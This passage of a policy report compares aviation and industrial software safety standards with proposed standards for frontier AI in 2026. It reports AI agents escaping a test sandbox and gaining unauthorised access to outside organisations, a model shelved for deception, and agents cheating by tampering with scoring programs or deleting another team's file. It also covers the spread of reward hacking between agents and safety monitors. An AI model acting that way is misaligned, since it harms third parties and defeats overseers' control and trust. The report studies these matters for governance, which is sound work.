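| D | AI forecasts production on a separate computer that cannot affect the safety system |

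The report offers no way to justify Class III technology except at level D, where the technology cannot affect safety. For the other levels, the report assumes that the AI stops learning before the system enters service.

One suggested protection is a conventional program that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits. IEC 61508 described something similar in 2000, under the name "safety bag". This works well for a factory robot that can stop whenever it gets too close to a fence, but less well for the car, because a program that could tell when the network had missed a pedestrian would have to detect pedestrians itself.

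TR 5469 contains no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may treat even guidance of this kind as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. Requirements are supposed to follow in Part 1 of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, with guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024, and Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. The successor covers the same uses of AI as TR 5469.

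Some specialists doubt that tables of techniques can work for AI at all. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that simple rules linking a SIL to particular measures can hardly be extended to machine learning, and proposes that each developer argue why the chosen measures are sufficient. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, also recommends alternative safety arguments, because there are no generally agreed norms for AI safety practice. This approach would allow more designs, but as with aviation's Overarching Properties, companies could not know in advance how much evidence would be enough.

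### Aviation's objectives for less critical functions

Aviation has come closer to usable requirements. In 2019 EUROCAE's Working Group 114 began working with the G-34 committee of SAE International, an engineering society. EUROCAE had helped RTCA write DO-178C, but this time its American partner was SAE. The members come from industry, universities and the authorities. In April 2021 they published a review of the problems, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and outlined what a new standard would need.

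That standard is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Like DO-178C, it sets objectives that vary with the effect of a failure. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's two stages. Developers first design and validate the model, then implement and verify it on the intended hardware, relying heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart.

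The first issue excludes a great deal:

- **Critical functions:** it stops at Level C, so it does not cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.
- **Learning in service:** the model must not change after training.
- **Other kinds of training:** it covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer.
- **Security and human factors:** separate groups are studying these.

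Because the committee stopped at Level C, it did not have to replace MC/DC, which applies only at Level A. It still faced the traceability problem, because DO-178C requires low-level requirements from Level C upwards. The committee's answer relies partly on measured performance. In its presentation, it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This departs from DO-178C, in which a software level does not imply a failure rate.

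SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a public consultation in August. It at one point listed 31 December 2025 as its publication target, but another version of its list gives 30 June 2026 and still describes ED-324 as a draft. A second issue is supposed to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of that technique only in mid-2027.

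EASA is writing its own guidance and rules. It distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2), and AI that acts with little or no human intervention during operation (Level 3). These levels are unrelated to DO-178C's. A 283-page concept paper from March 2024 covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA published a proposed update on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), developers need evidence that a system performs safely within declared operating conditions and that its training data are representative. They must also give users enough information to understand the system's outputs, define a realistic role for people, and monitor the system in service.

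In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on these themes, together with acceptable means of compliance. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving towards those requirements in September 2026. The industry expects EASA to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, which would give it the same kind of legal support as DO-178C.

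### Carmakers did not wait

Carmakers put machine-learned software on public roads before they had a standard for it. ISO 26262 does not mention AI, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* takes this to mean that AI is permitted. Another car standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, such as when a camera system fails to recognise an obstacle.

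ISO published its first document specifically on the safety of AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024, 13 years after ISO 26262. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full standard. The document guides companies through setting safety requirements for AI, managing training data, testing the system and monitoring it on the road. Companies then combine the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough. The document covers AI in production vehicles other than mopeds, but gives no specific guidance on development tools that use AI.

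### What held the committees back

The committees have mainly produced guidance on machine learning. ARP6983/ED-324 comes closest to a demanding standard, but it permits machine learning only in a narrow range of functions and excludes those for which DO-178C is strictest.

The main cause of delay seems to be a lack of methods. TR 5469 says so directly about Class III, and the aviation committee describes its limits as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. An American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. There is less evidence that companies obstructed the work. The 1,800 comments could equally reflect resistance or careful reading of a long draft.

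Some of the delay is normal for these committees. ARP6983/ED-324 would have taken about seven years if it had met its June 2026 target, and DO-178C took nearly as long, even though it revised a familiar standard. EASA's proposals also had to fit the EU's AI Act, which came into force only in August 2024.

Legal backing affected what companies could do while the methods were missing, though it did not produce those methods. An aircraft manufacturer that wants to use a neural network for a Level A function still has to persuade the certification authority that the network is safe, without an agreed standard. ISO 26262 set no equivalent barrier for carmakers, so their customers and other road users were exposed to learned software while the committee was still working out how to judge it.

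## Whether law and commercial incentives could support such standards for frontier AI

Like carmakers, developers of frontier AI have mostly been free to release learned software before anyone has agreed how to judge it. DO-178C and IEC 61508 constrained companies because authorities and courts could penalise those that ignored them, customers asked for them, and competitors bore similar costs. By early December 2026, some of these conditions existed for frontier AI, but usually in a weaker form.

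### Europe's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, far more than estimates of the cost of certifying an aircraft system.

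Two incidents from the summer soon tested these powers. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal cases that month.

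Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. However, the Act's duties for the most capable models also cover risks that arise from developing them. If the exemption prevails, the Commission will have little control over the stage at which these incidents happened. Aviation has no such gap, because even a prototype needs official permission to fly.

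Even if the Commission won this argument, its power would differ from the power to withhold a type certificate. A company may release a model in the EU without prior approval and keep selling it while the Commission investigates, whereas an aircraft manufacturer loses sales when certification is delayed.

### Promises to the White House

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

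- controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies later agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors' work itself has no deadline.

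At the White House, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave the optimists' view of the accord, stressing its layers of auditing and the need for public confidence in the technology. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. According to the accord, codifying its measures may eventually make sense. Voluntary documents have gained force this way before. Germany's testing companies certified safety controllers against a draft, and OSHA accepted a standard written by an engineers' society.

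Sceptics point to what the companies promised, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also concluded that the country was keeping a self-regulatory framework.

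The sceptics are right about the accord as it stands. Engineers who approve aircraft software on the FAA's behalf apply objectives that the applicant did not write, but an AI auditor would check a company's controls against standards the company had set for itself. A strict audit could show that the company had met those standards, but not that they were demanding enough.

### Three bills and the nearest thing to a type certificate

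Three proposals in Congress would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Condition for releasing a model | Who tests it | Main weakness as a basis for standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve the release | Independent verification organisations | No Republican sponsor |
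| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company | Most measures start only after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR most resembles a type certificate because a developer would need approval before release. A regulator with that power could announce that it would accept a particular standard as evidence, as the FAA did with DO-178. The change might be smaller than it sounds, because companies can already submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release under an executive order of June 2026, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider MONITOR in effect a formal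 version of the administration's current approach.

SAFE's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Approval of releases alone would miss internal use, and a developer can run a dangerous model for months without selling it. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, a power that neither DO-178C nor IEC 61508 gives anyone.

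A fourth proposal resembles British safety law more than aviation regulation. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain models, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and had not published a text. Regulators and courts applying such a broad duty would look for evidence of good practice, which is how IEC 61508 gained legal influence in Britain.

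Hashim and colleagues call the new bills "an immensely positive sign". Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of SAFE, rejected the accord's approach: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But none of the three bills is law, and Congress's recent record gives reason to doubt that they will pass. Eleven AI bills passed committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

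### What the states add

State law already gives consensus standards a small role. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law works somewhat like OSHA's rule on good engineering practice, because a company can largely choose its methods but must then follow them. However, fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size, and the state cannot stop a release.

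Congress may weaken such laws. The Great American AI Act, a bill from June 2026, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state laws, but the three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. A developer facing different rules in several states might prefer one national standard, much as aircraft suppliers wanted consistent answers from different FAA offices.

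### Would developers accept the cost?

The main burden of certifying aircraft software is the engineers' time it takes. For a frontier AI developer, delay may be a greater burden, because a rival can release a better model while the developer is still testing. A company therefore has more reason to accept a strict standard if its rivals must meet it too.

Developers do sometimes accept delay without being forced to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's decision is evidence that voluntary restraint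 is possible even in a highly competitive market.

It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a demanding external standard. The company had set the standard itself and could have changed it. The gap was also short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Customers would have disliked a model that deceived them, but developers may do less about harms to people who never bought their product, just as aircraft suppliers expected to cut back on MC/DC if they could.

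Liability could give developers a reason to care about those harms. SAFE would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Bot Mutiny already lists a Hugging Face lawsuit in its record of the OpenAI incidents. Courts could then judge a developer against whatever standard the experts had written, as with carmakers after Germany's airbag ruling. Companies may therefore resist writing a standard that lawyers could use against them. But if they expect lawsuits anyway, they have more reason to want a document that shows which precautions are enough.

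Insurers and customers can enforce a standard only if it gives them something to check. An insurer sets premiums for a chemical plant partly from records of past accidents, but frontier AI has few comparable ones, and the worst losses could exceed what any insurer could pay. Customers can ask a developer for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but it covers the company's procedures and does not establish that a model is safe. A "SIL 2" sensor, by contrast, has at least met requirements specific to its job.

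Going public could push a developer toward demanding standards or away from them. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks and may face lawsuits if it misleads them, but investors also expect growth. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The day before, several prominent scientists had signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The shares still rose 17% on their first day (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The criticism did not stop investors from buying, though they may already have known about it or disagreed with it.

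AI standard-setters face more pressure from international rivalry than the committees behind DO-178 did. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, promised it would keep the United States the global leader in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Boeing and Airbus also compete with government support, but both need approval from the FAA and EASA to sell in the two largest Western markets. A strict American AI standard would not automatically bind a Chinese developer selling elsewhere.

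### Which committee could write the standard

Several organisations could host the work. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considers the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI the most active and best established. Participating countries have equal votes. The committee is slow and tends to wait for members to propose work, and most of its standards cost money to read. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also writes AI standards, but its participants are disproportionately American. Critics have accused the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, of accepting politically motivated proposals. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act.

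The White House Accord is another possible starting point, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But these six companies are not yet a consensus committee like those behind DO-178, which were open to outsiders and included the certification authorities. If only the developers attend the accord's meetings, no one there will have the power to reject a weak draft.

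Regulators would also need enough expertise to argue with the developers' engineers. In aviation, participants complained that the FAA lacked the coding experts to control parts of the DO-178C committee's work. Fort is optimistic about AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. They have technical staff, official standing and contacts with each other. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would gain strong powers under SAFE. But expertise is of limited use without access to the evidence. The AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their agents had attacked outsiders.

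Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision neither precedent left entirely to a committee. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to make it. They cite Britain's nuclear industry, where an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. No public authority has set comparable figures for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues admit that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base release decisions on such limits alone, so a committee could not simply derive its requirements from the limits.

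### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to do costly safety work may also be agreeing to release products more slowly, which can break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

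Altman's view has some support from the history of standards. American companies have sat on standards committees for over a century, and a 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies can face, though it does not protect the companies taking part. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict stand against a steel conduit maker that had helped pack a standards meeting to keep out plastic conduit. An open committee with balanced membership is much safer than a private understanding between competitors. A rule that every model must pass certain tests would be easier to defend than an agreement to release no new models for six months, even if the tests took six months.

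Most antitrust experts who responded to a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Careful procedures could therefore probably overcome the obstacle of antitrust law. But until the courts resolve the lawsuit, lawyers may advise companies to share less with each other than useful safety work requires.

### Recognition in more than one country

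Americans and Europeans drafted the aviation standard together, which let suppliers do the work once for both markets. AI developers also sell the same model in many countries, so they would benefit from a similar arrangement.

The politics are less favourable. Europe is preparing legal cases against American companies, while the American president wants those companies to police themselves. The European Commission could accept a standard as evidence under the AI Act, but there is not yet an American regulator with matching powers. MONITOR or SAFE could create one, which would give the two sides a practical reason to compare requirements.

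China would be harder to include, since the United States treats it as a rival in AI and restricts its access to advanced chips. Fort nevertheless sees room for limited cooperation, and compares three groups of countries:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, the EU and other countries that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for models |
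| The United States and China, possibly with others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, and they predate the accord and the Commission's dispute with the American developers. They still suggest a workable order, in which like-minded countries agree on strict requirements first while American and Chinese experts start with procedures that help both sides. DO-178 began in much the same way, with two organisations whose members already wanted to approve each other's aircraft. Even the American and European authorities do not yet share that aim for frontier AI.

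### The conditions compared

| Condition behind the precedents | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An authority can keep an unsafe product off the market | The EU can restrict models but does not approve them in advance; the American bills are not law | Partial |
| The law gives companies a reason to follow a standard | EU law and California's law do to some extent; the White House Accord is voluntary | Partial |
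| A public body or the law guides how much risk is acceptable | No authority has set figures for frontier AI | Absent |
| Companies expect to pay for harm to outsiders | Lawsuits have begun, but clear liability rules are only proposed | Partial |
| Customers and insurers can ask for proof of safety | Certificates cover management procedures, not the safety of a model | Partial |
| Competitors bear the same costs | EU rules apply to everyone selling there; no equivalent applies in the United States | Partial |
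| An open committee can write the requirements | Suitable organisations exist, but none has the role that RTCA had in aviation | Partial |
| Regulators can take part as technical equals | Government institutes have experts but depend on developers for information | Partial |
| Companies can cooperate without serious antitrust risk | Open standards work is usually lawful, but a lawsuit is pending | Partial |
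| Authorities in the main markets recognise the same standard | The United States, the EU and China have no common standard to recognise | Absent |

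## Whether there is enough technical agreement and time to write such standards for frontier AI

Even a regulator with the power to enforce a standard for frontier AI would need a committee that knew what the standard should require. The DO-178B committee could draw on a decade of experience. Many developers already reviewed their requirements, controlled versions and traced tests back to requirements, and the committee knew from two earlier editions where vague wording caused trouble. It also included less settled material, such as MC/DC, which it made compulsory while researchers were still working on the definition. A committee for frontier AI could also start without complete agreement, but it would need some common practice to write down.

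### What developers already do

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. In most of them, the company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and adds safeguards if the model crosses a threshold.

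Developers differ more in how well they do this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so the exact grades are open to dispute, but with a gap this wide, a committee could usefully turn the leaders' practice into a minimum for everyone.

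Some developers are also adopting safety cases, in which they explain why their evidence shows that a system is safe enough for a particular use, much as an aircraft applicant can in an assurance case. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the documents that developers should prepare before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member must write a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.

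By November OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Several of these practices have counterparts in DO-178B:

| Practice under DO-178B | OpenAI's counterpart in late 2026 | Main difference |
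|---|---|---|
| Show that the software meets its requirements | Argue that a training run is safe enough | Nobody has specified everything the model should do |
| Have someone other than the author check the work | Dissent report and vetoes by senior reviewers | No outside authority has to accept the result |
| Keep records that link requirements, code and tests | Keep tamper-proof records of what agents did | The records show behaviour, but do not trace it to a requirement |
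| Track problems until they are resolved | Investigate serious incidents and publish the findings | OpenAI decides what changes to make |

A committee could use much of this, especially the parts on containment, records and review. But the practices are only months old, and OpenAI expected to revise its guidelines within weeks. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

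### The safety engineers' critique

Researchers at the University of York, a centre for safety engineering, doubt that the AI field has understood the safety case method it is borrowing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most published work on frontier safety cases deals with the decision to release a finished model. In that work, the developer tests the model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but their case for safety rests on decisions made throughout development to reduce danger. For an AI model, these decisions might include removing weapons-related material from the training data, or avoiding a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

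OpenAI's guidelines, which came out six months later, partly answer this criticism because they apply during training. The York researchers also object that AI developers, unlike engineers in other industries, cannot derive their safety requirements from existing regulations and standards. This objection is harder to answer. A carmaker can look up the ISO 26262 requirements for ASIL D, but an AI developer has no equivalent. It is also unclear which hazards a safety case should cover, and who decides. For example, a model that pursues a badly specified goal might count as a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

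People who want standards for frontier AI also disagree about what form the standards should take. Feakins and colleagues oppose an earlier proposal to turn common safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit one system and change with it. They favour standards for individual hazards, similar to the automotive levels. DO-178C differs from a safety case in that an applicant does not have to argue that the standard's objectives are sufficient.

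### Grading a model that has no fixed use

DO-178C and IEC 61508 both grade software by what could happen if it failed in its intended use. A general-purpose model might summarise emails for one customer and operate a power company's network for another, so its developer cannot determine the worst effect of a failure in the same way.

One solution is to grade each application rather than the model. The power company would have to show that its system was safe with the model in it, just as a plant owner must for a safety function built from bought components. This works where a customer controls the use. It does not cover a person who asks a public chatbot for help with a weapon, or an agent that escapes from its developer's test environment, because neither case has an application to grade.

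Developers' capability thresholds fill part of this gap by grading a model by the harm it could do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Feakins and colleagues see a possible analogy with SILs, since in both schemes a higher grade calls for stronger protection. But a SIL specifies how reliable the protection must be, while under the word "sufficiently" the company decides that itself. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards. An aircraft supplier also knows its software level before anyone writes code, whereas an AI developer may discover a model's capabilities only after training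 it.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that defined the threshold. The threshold did prompt expensive precautions, as a grade should, including new monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs. But a company that can rewrite its grades when a model approaches them has more freedom than an aircraft manufacturer, which has to persuade an authority to accept a lower software level.

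### Cheating rates beside SILs

A standard with numerical targets would need a way to measure how often models misbehave. Some measurements exist. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a security startup, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Each figure is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range as 0.8% to 62.8%. The last column below shows where the same number would fall among the SILs for functions that rarely act:

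| Model | Runs with cheating | SIL range containing the same number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | SIL 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | SIL 1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | None |

We cannot conclude that Astra has achieved SIL 2, because a SIL describes how often protective equipment fails when needed, whereas cheating occurs during an agent's ordinary work. Cheating is also usually less serious than such a failure. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. Dangerous acts may be much rarer than this. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such lapses are a warning about more serious settings.

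Agents also act far more often than emergency equipment. The SIL 2 range in the table is for a function that acts less than once a year. If an agent did one task an hour and cheated on 0.8% of its tasks, it would cheat an average of 0.008 times an hour. The weakest hourly limit in IEC 61508, for SIL 1, is 0.00001 dangerous failures, which is 800 times lower.

A cheating rate is also much less stable than the failure rate of a valve. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they made four models cheat more. The measured rate also depends on how thoroughly auditors look for cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of the successful attempts made under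 ordinary instructions. The percentages have different bases, but that explains only part of the gap.

AI agents also do not fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Two sensors on a pressure vessel can fail together if moisture gets into both, but an AI agent can pick up a fault directly from another agent.

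Even if a model's cheating rate is stable, a measured average would not be strong enough evidence. By the 3/n rule, evaluators would need 300 representative runs with no cheating to show with 95% confidence that the model cheats in fewer than 1% of runs. A model whose true rate was 0.8% would be under that limit but would pass the test only about 9% of the time.

A monitor that watches the agent would be easier to compare with a SIL, because it is meant to act when something goes wrong. OpenAI's guidelines call for monitors that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. A committee could define "nearly all" as, say, 99 in 100, and have testers check this by planting examples of misbehaviour. The test would give little evidence of how well the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

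Examining the model's internals might reveal some of those. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team was moving towards work that could produce results within 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. So a standard could not yet require developers to trace a model's behaviour to its causes the way DO-178C requires them to trace code to requirements.

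### Three years and ten doublings

Frontier AI differs most from the precedents in the time available to write standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a software task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double ten times while a committee spent three years writing a standard.

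| Document | Time to write | Doublings in that time at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178, first edition | 20 months | 5 to 6 |
| DO-178B | About 3 years | 10 |
| DO-178C | About 7 years | 23 |
| IEC 61508, from task group to first parts | About 13 years | 43 |

Ten doublings multiply the length of task by 1,024. In November 2026 the best public models could handle tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, so after three years they would manage tasks that take about 14 working years. This is not a forecast, because the trend may slow and the measure may mean little for tasks that long. It also measures ability at software work, not danger. But models have already advanced a long way in less time than a committee might need to write a standard. In March 2025 they could handle tasks of about an hour. A committee that began work that month at the speed of DO-178B would still have had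 more than a year to go when models reached 27 hours, although METR had by then moved to harder tasks.

The first edition of DO-178 shows that committees can write a standard faster if they make it less ambitious. It mostly collected existing good practice, and it was so vague that it soon needed revision. A quick first edition for frontier AI would probably have similar faults, so it would also need revising soon.

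### Two European attempts

The EU has tried both a fast way of writing detailed rules for AI and the usual one. The fast way was the code of practice for general-purpose models that the AI Act called for. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Work began on 30 September 2024. The experts published three drafts for comment and then the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The process took just over nine months. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles between two and three times in that period.

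The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must:

- write a safety framework and follow it
- assess at least four risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation
- decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept
- send the AI Office a report on each model before release
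- bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions
- report serious incidents to the authorities

This is more than most developers did before, and it has changed what they document. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight.

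The drafters worked faster partly because they did not need consensus. The chairs wrote the text and did not need the companies' votes, so they could finish without Meta, which refused to sign. They also left the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies, which set their own risk tiers and criteria. DO-178C, by contrast, requires every developer of Level A software to meet the same 71 objectives. The code also has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. Companies may use it to show that they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

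JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, followed the usual process. It is writing standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than for general-purpose models. In 2023 the European Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to exceptional measures that would let some drafts skip the final vote, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were late.

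JTC 21's delay in writing standards led to a proposal to delay the law they were meant to support. JTC 21 had to cover a wide range of products, so a committee with a narrower task might be quicker. But high-risk systems are in some ways an easier subject than frontier AI, because their intended use is usually known.

### Could the objectives stay fixed while the methods change?

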